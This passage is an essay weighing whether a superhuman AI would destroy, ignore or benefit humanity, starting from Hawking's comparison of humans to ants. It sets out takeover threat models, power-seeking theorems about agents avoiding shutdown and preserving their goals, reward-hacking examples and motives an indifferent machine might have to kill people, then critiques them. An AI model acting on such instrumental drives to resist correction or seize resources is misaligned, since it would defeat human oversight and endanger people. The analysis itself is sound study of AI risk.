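# Would a superhuman machine intelligence be catastrophic or beneficial for humans? The argument from humans and ants

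## The question and the comparison with ants

A superintelligence, which some writers call a "superhuman machine intelligence", is a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among the companies that now aim to build one. The question of whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic or beneficial for humans is older, and people who discuss it often compare the machine's relation to humans with humans' relation to ants or termites. Some people conclude from this ant comparison that the machine would destroy us without malice, while others conclude that it would pursue its own goals and leave us alone.

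Sam Altman put the gloomy reading bluntly in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post published before OpenAI, the company he now runs, existed. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought it could kill everyone without being evil, and that the likelier danger was a machine that does not care about us either way. Such a machine would wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could use resources that humans are using. Altman compared humans to bacteria and viruses rather than to ants. People wash these microbes off their hands, with no ill will, to keep them from getting in the way.

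The comparison with ants comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions on Reddit in 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers. A computing teacher had complained that the press made Hawking sound like a believer in "evil AI". Hawking replied that the risk lies in competence rather than malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project does not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley that the project will flood, "too bad for the ants". Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, gave a fuller version in a 2016 TED talk. He said that people step over ants on the pavement and sometimes take trouble not to hurt them, but destroy a colony without a qualm when it is on a building site. Harris meant this as a warning, though his example also shows people sparing ants.

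Other people have made the comparison with different animals. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imagined a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares us to gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, wondered in 2015 whether people would end up as family pets or as ants that get stepped on. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superhuman machine might be as far ahead of us as we are of "frogs or fieldmice".

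The argument depends heavily on the choice of animal. Dogs can't understand a mortgage any more than ants can, yet people feed dogs, pay their vets and mourn them. The size of the gap in intelligence therefore cannot explain why people treat the two animals differently, and anyone who chooses ants for the comparison has already assumed that the machine would not care about humans.

### Four claims in one picture

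In this literature, a goal is whatever result an agent steers towards. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, whether or not it desires anything. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. Hawking relied on this distinction when he was asked whether a machine that never evolved would have any drive to survive. He answered that a designed machine could in principle have any goal, but that it would probably come to seek survival and resources as steps towards that goal.

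A machine is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. Indifference is narrower and means giving human welfare no weight, for or against. For example, an overprotective machine that locked everybody indoors could be misaligned without being indifferent.

With these terms in hand, the ant comparison comes apart into four claims:

- The gap: the machine's abilities exceed ours about as vastly as ours exceed an ant's.
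- Opacity: we could not grasp what it was trying to do, as no ant has any notion of hydroelectric power.
- Indifference: our welfare would carry no weight in its decisions.
- Overlap: it would harm us only where something it wanted collided with something we needed.

These claims are largely independent. A vet is far more capable than a cat, and the cat doesn't understand what the needle is for, but the vet is trying to help it. A machine could also be far more capable than we are and still explain its aims in terms we could understand. Supporters of the comparison therefore need a separate argument for each claim. For indifference, they usually offer the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

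Even if someone grants all four, it follows only that humans come to harm where their needs conflict with the machine's projects, and nowhere else. The ant comparison doesn't include how large that conflict would be, so either conclusion needs a further assumption. The conclusion that the machine would crush us requires the conflict to be nearly total. Altman adds this assumption in a parenthesis, where he remarks that most goals could use the resources people are using. The reasoning behind it is usually called instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give reason to seek the same means. The conclusion that the machine would leave us alone requires the conflict to be small, perhaps because the machine could get what it needs more easily somewhere else.

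In Hawking's example, flooding a valley drowns the ants there, but ants in the next valley are unaffected and ants in general survive. Read literally, this is a local disaster. It illustrates human extinction only if the machine's projects reach everywhere humans live, and no fact about insects can establish the scale or location of those projects.

### What "catastrophic" and "beneficial" cover

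The worst outcome is extinction. The next worst is an event that kills a great many people but leaves survivors who can rebuild. In the third outcome, usually called disempowerment, people live on, perhaps in comfort, but no longer have a say in what happens to the world. In the fourth, humans keep their influence, and life with the machine resembles life with any other powerful technology. The best outcome is a great gain, such as an end to most disease and poverty and a long and flourishing future.

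Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be catastrophic or that great gain would be beneficial. Survival without influence is harder to classify, and that is what we would have if the machine left us alone. Ants have no say in human affairs, and there are a great many ants. Whether a human life like that would be a catastrophe depends on how much one cares about steering the future compared with living decently in it. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of experts who expect "extinction or permanent disempowerment" from a machine beyond human control, which groups the two outcomes together. Someone who expects the machine to ignore us has reason to judge them separately.

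Coexistence means that humans go on living alongside a superintelligence, in numbers and conditions they could accept. In coexistence without understanding, people also cannot grasp what the superintelligence is doing or why. Humans could lose influence in either case.

Some experts also use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach that level between 2025 and 2030. These percentages don't measure the chance of extinction, because an event could far exceed these thresholds and leave humanity's long-run prospects intact.

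### How opinion divides

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest series of estimates for the extreme outcomes. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and to divide their probability among five kinds of long-run outcome. The first survey had 352 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

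*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 wave, by which time the number of respondents had grown to 2,778. The median probability given to an extremely good outcome had fallen to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one was still 5%. The means were higher, at 23% and 9% across the 2,704 answers tabulated in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, because a minority gave very large numbers at each end. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

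AI Impacts published its latest survey wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. The figure most people quote comes from a differently worded question, about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"; *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the full wording. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.hu, reports a new median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median in 2023 was 5%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance.

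A median of 10% can make the researchers seem to agree more than they do. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, some as high as 100%. He concludes from this that the field cannot agree on anything. That is a little too strong, but the researchers were clearly not reporting a known quantity.

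The sample also has weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten replied. Its researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to.

It is hard to say which way more answers from those companies would shift the result. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. But the interviewers found the twelve through their own contacts, and safety team members are heavily overrepresented in the group.

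People also misquote the survey question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told the Washington State broadcaster that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". But the researchers were estimating the chance of either extinction or disempowerment. Some of that 10% may be for futures in which everybody survives but humans are no longer in charge, and there is no way to tell how much from the combined figure.

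Critics object to putting numbers on this at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction offer nothing one could prove or disprove. She has a point about the percentages, which are guesses about an unprecedented event. But we can still examine the reasons behind them, even if we can't check the forecasts. The survey figures leave those reasons out, so they don't show, for example, whether a researcher who answers 10% is thinking of a machine indifferent to humans or of a dictator with an obedient one.

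In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons behind the disagreement over AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme that has featured many of the best-known people in the debate. They used language models to break the guests' remarks about AI risk into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and had the models identify where the arguments in each pair diverged.

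Of 9,182 pairs, 82% reached conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the underlying disagreements, and forecasts made up 26%. Both shares were well above what one would expect from how often such premises occur in the arguments. Current facts accounted for 19% and values for 11%, both less than expected.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger from superhuman AI is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

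Koçak and colleagues see a split between emergence and design across the debate on existential risk. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans in them. Optimists reply that nobody has a credible near-term path to such a machine, or that a machine designed by people will lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Hawking was answering this last objection in 2015.

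Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but the method has limits. One host chose all the guests, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Speakers leave values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Koçak and colleagues reply that they recovered many of these values, and that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months of discussion, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models. That explanation seems right for extinction, which nobody on either side wants. It is less convincing for a future in which humans survive without influence, because two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether that outcome was a disaster.

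### Five positions

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. In the first, whoever builds superintelligence first dominates everyone else. In the second, humans lose control of the machine and then lose their lives or their future. In the third, AI replaces much human work but doesn't change the basic shape of civilisation. None of the three covers a machine that escapes human control and then ignores people or treats them well, as the comparisons with ants and pets suggest it might. Sorting opinions by how they respond to the ant comparison gives five positions instead.

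The most pessimistic writers accept all four claims, add that the machine's projects would conflict with human needs almost everywhere, and conclude that an indifferent machine would destroy us. Others accept the same claims but expect little conflict, so they think machines would go their own way and leave us alone. A third group allows that the machine might not care about us but thinks that trade, law and rivalry among many machines would protect us, because machines that harmed humans would lose more than they gained. A fourth group rejects the premise of indifference and expects the machine to care about us and make us better off. A fifth group denies that the gap between machines and humans will ever be like the gap between humans and ants.

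## The case that an indifferent machine would destroy us

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave this argument its academic form in a 2012 paper and expanded it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented it to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom stated it with much less confidence than Yudkowsky. The philosopher Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom claimed to have only a rough sketch of a case for fearing that superintelligence would, by default, lead to existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something about as final. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that under anything like current circumstances, the death of literally everyone is "the obvious thing that would happen".

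The reasoning they share has five steps:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Whatever that goal was, the machine would probably have reason to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources (instrumental convergence).
3. Its makers would fail to give it any concern for people (indifference).
4. It would become so capable that nobody could stop it (decisive advantage).
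5. In pursuing its goal it would use up or spoil what people need to live, and they would die as a by-product.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill can serve any purpose, so he sees no reason why greater intelligence should determine a machine's goals. A highly intelligent machine might have no goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

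Bostrom gives two answers to the common objection that a mind so far beyond ours would see that it is wrong to wipe out a species for the sake of paperclips. The first comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. The second doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who grasped them, a machine could plan superbly without having the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on any future Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

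This reply succeeds partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly, and it leaves the thesis rather modest. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, and that some may be much harder to build than others. The thesis doesn't establish which goals a machine would have if people trained it on human writing to do human work. Gallow suggests that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some random thing, though he sets the point aside for the sake of argument. The orthogonality thesis removes the hope that intelligence automatically brings kindness, but it doesn't show that the machine will be unkind.

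### Means that suit most goals

Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. A machine can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a machine that no longer wanted paperclips would stop making them. Bostrom thinks preserving the goal is more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and need not care which copy is running. He also lists self-improvement, better technology and more resources as instrumental goals.

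Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives" and said they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading, because people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom also describes cases where an agent would willingly change its goals. For example, it might come to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others would trust it in a bargain. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If they are right, a machine could be perfectly rational about means and still let its makers correct it.

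### A worked example

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simplified version of their example, an agent can either switch off immediately or stay on and choose between room A and room B. All three outcomes are permanent.

Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three places in six ways. Being switched off gets the top reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent does best by staying on. This is because the other two places are out of reach once the agent is off, not because it fears being switched off. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, switching off would be the best choice in only one of every hundred arrangements.

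Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and V is the largest total reward it can collect from there on. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values the next period relative to this one. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the agent becomes more patient.

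Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off gets only one draw, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can move between two rooms, and stay in either, gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. If it can stay in one room but has to leave the other every time it visits, its power falls between these values, at about 7/12 for a very patient agent.

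The general theorem applies when one action leads to a relabelled copy of every option another action offers, and possibly to more. Across all the ways of reshuffling the rewards among outcomes, the action that keeps more options open is best at least as often as the other. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result beyond perfect optimisers to many decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting. These include any that choose by expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability.

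Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might behave like this. They leave it to later work to extend their result from perfect agents to trained ones.

### From useful to catastrophic

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom says that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects that a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to get it. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources will make you wait longer.

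Defenders sometimes reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the machine's desires, which we are supposed to know nothing about. Gallow is right that what counts as a cost depends on what the agent wants, but the chance of failure depends on its ability, and a more capable agent will fail less often at most things.

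The milk example also depends on the errand ending. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, or as many digits of pi, never runs out of uses for matter and energy. So this part of the argument covers machines with an open-ended goal in the outside world, which is much narrower than "almost any final goal". However, one open-ended goal among several is enough to cause the problem.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if machines tend to pursue power, they may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. But a truly indifferent machine would have no such scruples, at least about humans.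 His example therefore bears on whether the machine would be indifferent, and does little to weaken the claim that an indifferent machine would seek power.

More specifically, he objects that the theorem concerns whether an agent would avoid being shut down, whereas the argument requires machines that would set out to disempower us. He adds that Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but give little support for this.

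Thorstad then imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If we split "off" in the worked example into a thousand kinds of sheep-counting, the same reasoning implies that nearly every arrangement of rewards sends the agent to Dreamland. If machines really would go there, we can remove the danger by telling them about it. But a sensible machine might treat all thousand kinds of sheep-counting as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

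Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by reshuffling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

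Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea without counting states. On his simplest definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every set of probabilities over outcomes that it could from the other, and at least one more. He assumes we know only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others, not which ones it prefers. The agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with more power, since it gives up no options. If the new position improves its options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

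This deals with Dreamland fairly well. A machine that stays in the world can normally enter Dreamland and count sheep later, but one that enters Dreamland can't come back. Similarly, surviving is better for the machine than being destroyed, because a machine that survives can always choose to do nothing.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. His proof uses a choice between two positions, with ten possible outcomes. From the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving each of the other nine with a 1/9 chance. From the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome it chooses to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

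An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster will choose the position that lets it rule out the disaster. It is then certain to be satisfied, whereas the other position would give it an 11/12 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the position that gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome over the one that gives it 1/9. We can't say which position gives an agent more power until we know something about what the agent wants.

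Tarsney allows one exception, for an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever its goal, such an agent is better placed than it would be in almost any other position. A machine with a good chance of reaching that position would have reason to try, unless it was already doing very well or trying would set back its goal a great deal. But in a crowded world where no agent can hope for anything like absolute power, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting how machines will behave.

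Gallow is more sceptical. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would favour. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Despite this difference, he and Tarsney both find that rationality alone biases agents towards some choices, and both think that predicting what a particular machine would do usually takes more information about its goals or its situation.

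### Would the machine really be indifferent?

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that a superhuman machine would be indifferent to us is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only by how many descendants they left. People understand this and use contraception anyway. He thinks a company can likewise train a machine to behave as its makers want, and the machine can learn exactly what they want without coming to want it.

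Small-scale failures of this kind are easy to find, and Thorstad describes several. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doesn't deny that such things will keep happening, but he doubts that they will grow into indifference to human life. A machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. He thinks the frightening examples assume that programmers must specify goals as crude instructions. Stuart Russell, for instance, imagined a machine that we ask to cure cancer as fast as possible and that gives everybody tumours so it can run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o,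 an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, and it refused for the obvious moral reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can know what people value without valuing it. A system that is very good at predicting what a kind person would say will say kind things whether or not kindness plays any part in what it does. That seems right, but Thorstad's conversation is still good evidence that language models no longer misunderstand instructions in the way Russell feared. It is poor evidence about what such a model would do with real power.

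But the reply only shows that the machine *might* be indifferent. The evolution analogy doesn't show much more, since people who use contraception often love their children, and many care about animals too. Human goals drifted away from what evolution selected for, but humans didn't become indifferent to everything else. Even a little concern for humans might change the outcome.

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with anything like human values. His claim was more persuasive when researchers expected to write a machine's goals by hand. Tarsney says he doesn't know whether alignment will be hard, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real machines will be anything like random.

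### Would anybody be able to stop it?

A machine with a use for our resources would be catastrophic for us only if it could take them. The usual argument that it could begins with AI systems doing AI research. Better systems would build better successors, which might quickly become much more capable than humans. Rendall and colleagues add that such machines could copy themselves, so they might outnumber people as well as outperform them. The researchers also argue that if superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage over the others, a superintelligence outside anyone's control could gain that dominance for itself. They mention as reasons for doubt that new ideas still have to get through procurement and production, and that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents could frustrate even a superintelligence.

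Many objections to the 2025 book concern this step. One is that intelligence doesn't lead to power. The most intelligent people don't run the world, and a machine with an IQ of 200 might be no better than a professor at winning over a suspicious public. Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that persuasion and political skill are themselves kinds of intelligence, so a mind far better than politicians at everything they do would beat them at politics.

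Defenders of the book add that IQs of 160 and 200 are close together compared with the gap they have in mind. They also point to men like Cortés, who overthrew an empire with a small force and great cunning. Critics suspect survivorship bias, because people remember the adventurers who won and forget equally able ones who didn't. Conquerors are weak evidence for either side about the effects of a much larger gap, because they were roughly as intelligent as the people they conquered.

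Other readers object that the book treats the machine as a single agent with a fixed purpose. Even identical copies of a program may not cooperate. When two copies of Stockfish, a chess program, play each other, their goals conflict because each is trying to win for its own side. But whether copies cooperate depends on the goal, and two copies of a machine whose goal is more paperclips, whoever makes them, would have good reason to work together. Bostrom imagined software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society, and thought it might make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. If machines with different goals were evenly matched, none would have a decisive advantage, and the argument would have to show that all of them together were dangerous to us.

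### Reasons to kill without malice

Bostrom's 2014 book describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi. The machine would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats, and Gallow quotes Bostrom's remark that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certaintly constitute physical resources". Soares and other defenders of the argument have described several separate motives.

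The crudest reason an indifferent machine might destroy us is fuel. Plants and animals store energy, and a machine that needed energy quickly could burn them. By one rough estimate, a square metre of living matter holds only about as much energy as the same area receives from the sun in ten days. But the machine would take this energy as well as the sun's, as long as it got more energy from living things than it spent collecting them.

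The machine's industry could also kill us as a side effect. If the machine surrounded the sun with collectors to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze. Opponents of this argument point out that the machine would need to let through only a tiny fraction of that light to keep us alive.

An indifferent machine might also destroy us to keep us from building a rival. People who have built one superintelligence can probably build another, perhaps with a different goal, and getting rid of the people might be easier than protecting everything against whatever they build next.

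Being useful wouldn't protect us for long either. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and most of those left are alive because people like having them. A sufficiently advanced machine could turn the matter in our bodies into something that served it better than we did.

Only some of these motives require total or near-total indifference. Burning us for fuel does, because the gain is so small next to everything else in the solar system that the slightest concern for us would outweigh it. Blocking out the sun is similar, if the machine could leave a gap for our sunlight with little effort. Even a machine that was fond of people might fear a rival and want to stop them building one, but it could do that by taking away their chip factories instead of killing them.

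The idea that the machine would fear rivals is also in some tension with the idea that it would have a decisive advantage. If nobody can stop the machine, it is hard to see why it would fear what people might build. The motive makes most sense early on, before the machine has secured its position, but that is also when exterminating humanity would be hardest.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) develops a version of the argument that avoids these complications by focusing on permanent disempowerment. Machines could permanently disempower people by seeking and keeping power over them, even if they had no reason to kill them.

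### How much weight each premise carries

If a machine had an open-ended goal and gave no weight to human life, and nobody could stop it, it would spare people only when killing them would hinder its goal more than help it. If it had enough control over matter and energy, that would rarely be the case. The argument for extinction looks sound if its premises are true, but some of its defenders are more confident in them than the evidence justifies.

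The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the machine would be indifferent to us. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and the formal results assume that we don't know the machine's goals. If the machine cared about us even slightly, the argument that it would take control might still hold, but the argument that it would kill everyone would be much weaker. How much a machine would care depends on how training shapes the goals of the machines people build, and we are unlikely to learn that by reasoning about all possible minds.

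## The case that machines would go their own way and leave us alone

Several scientists and writers accept that a superintelligence might care little about us, but expect its projects to rarely conflict with our needs. They think its concerns would be so different from ours, and the resources it wanted so plentiful elsewhere, that machines and humans would go their separate ways.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, helped invent long short-term memory, a type of neural network that phones later used to recognise speech. He has predicted for decades that superintelligent machines would go their own way. His first reason, given in the consultancy BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is that most beings care mainly about others like themselves, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. Politicians are interested in other politicians and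 frogs in other frogs, so superintelligent machines would be interested in each other. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he adds that we should fear those who share our goals, since we may have to fight them for the same things. He points out that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs, though he admits that humans have wiped out many species by accident.

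His second reason is that most resources lie beyond Earth. In *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (Tian, 2024), an interview for the Chinese outlet Jazzyear, he says that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and that our biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. He therefore expects almost all AIs to end up far from Earth. In a 2016 talk reported in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why a machine would stay here when it could leave, even if it had come to see us as a threat.

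The point about shared goals is weaker than it looks, because two parties can fight over something they want for different reasons. A woodpecker and a logger have no goal in common, but they both need the tree. Schmidhuber seems to accept this in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he expects AIs to have many different goals, often partly in conflict with ours, and physical resources to determine which goals help their AIs multiply and dominate. Machines content with very little would fall behind in that competition. So the case that machines would leave us alone depends mostly on his second reason, that they would go somewhere else.

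He also expects curiosity to protect us for a while, since machines would be very interested in humans until they understood life and civilisation. He once proposed giving a machine the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything it observed, and thought it would then value people for making science and art. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a machine could meet this goal much better without us. It could build devices that each generate complicated output from a short number and then reveal that number. Each output would be a puzzle with a simple answer, and the machine could solve thousands or millions of them in the time a conversation takes.

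This objection defeats the proposal as stated. It is weaker against a machine that is curious because it needs to know how the world works, since puzzles it invented would not teach it that. But this kind of curiosity ends once the machine has learned what it needs, as Schmidhuber himself says.

### Living beside something we don't understand

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, imagines a similar outcome in which the machines don't move away. He regards everything that follows rules, from a brain to a weather system, as computing. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) imagines a future "civilization of AIs" with its own history. He thinks it would work more like the systems we see in nature, and that we could no longer describe its activity in terms of goals we recognise. In *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*,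 Wolfram (2023) adds that even very simple rules produce very rich behaviour, most of which doesn't yet connect with anything humans understand or care about.

Faggella, in *Stephen Wolfram*, summarises Wolfram's claim that weather and geology may involve computation as sophisticated as the human mind's. If so, we already live among processes that are as complex as thought and take no notice of us, and a society of machines would be one more. This leaves open whether we could understand the machines' goals, but living alongside something we don't understand would not be new.

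But living alongside nature is not particularly safe. People have coped with plague and drought partly because nature doesn't act to stop them protecting themselves, as a machine pursuing a goal might. Wolfram doesn't promise safety. He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do except by running them step by step. No arrangement will therefore stay exactly as we set it up, and people who want to preserve anything, including the human species, will eventually have to act.

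Wolfram also gives a reason to doubt that the machines would start out uninvolved with us. In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he says that we necessarily pull computation in human directions when we try to make it do things we care about. Companies are building AI to do human work, so their machines will at first have work to do on Earth.

The fullest fictional account of machines going their own way is *Golem XIV* by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, published in stages between 1973 and 1981. The American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan its wars. Golem, the last of the series, loses interest in strategy and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on the defects of human beings and on its own nature. It believes that gaps separate the levels of intelligence, and that a mind that crosses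 one can no longer talk to those below. For a time it limits its own growth so that it can still talk to people. Then it falls silent, and the book leaves open what has become of it. Another machine, Honest Annie, had never communicated much with humans.

Lem shows that the idea is coherent, but a novel can't show much more than that. He also makes it easier for Golem to leave humans behind by giving it an interest in understanding rather than in making things. Even that interest could require a lot of resources, since understanding as much as possible would take a great deal of computing power.

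James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, thought machines might have a reason to stay and look after the Earth. According to that hypothesis, living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted electronic beings that would think perhaps 10,000 times faster than we do and see us roughly as we see plants. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and the living world helps keep the planet cool. Severe overheating would ruin the Earth for electronic life too, so Lovelock expected the machines to want to keep the living world going.

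This gives even an indifferent machine a selfish reason not to wreck the biosphere, but it protects algae and forests better than people, who are currently warming the planet. The Sun will also take hundreds of millions of years to brighten enough to matter much, and a superintelligence could perhaps put up a sunshade instead. Lovelock himself thought that organic life would eventually give way to its successors. His argument also fits badly with Schmidhuber's, because machines that had moved to the asteroid belt would not need a cool Earth.

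### The argument from ecology

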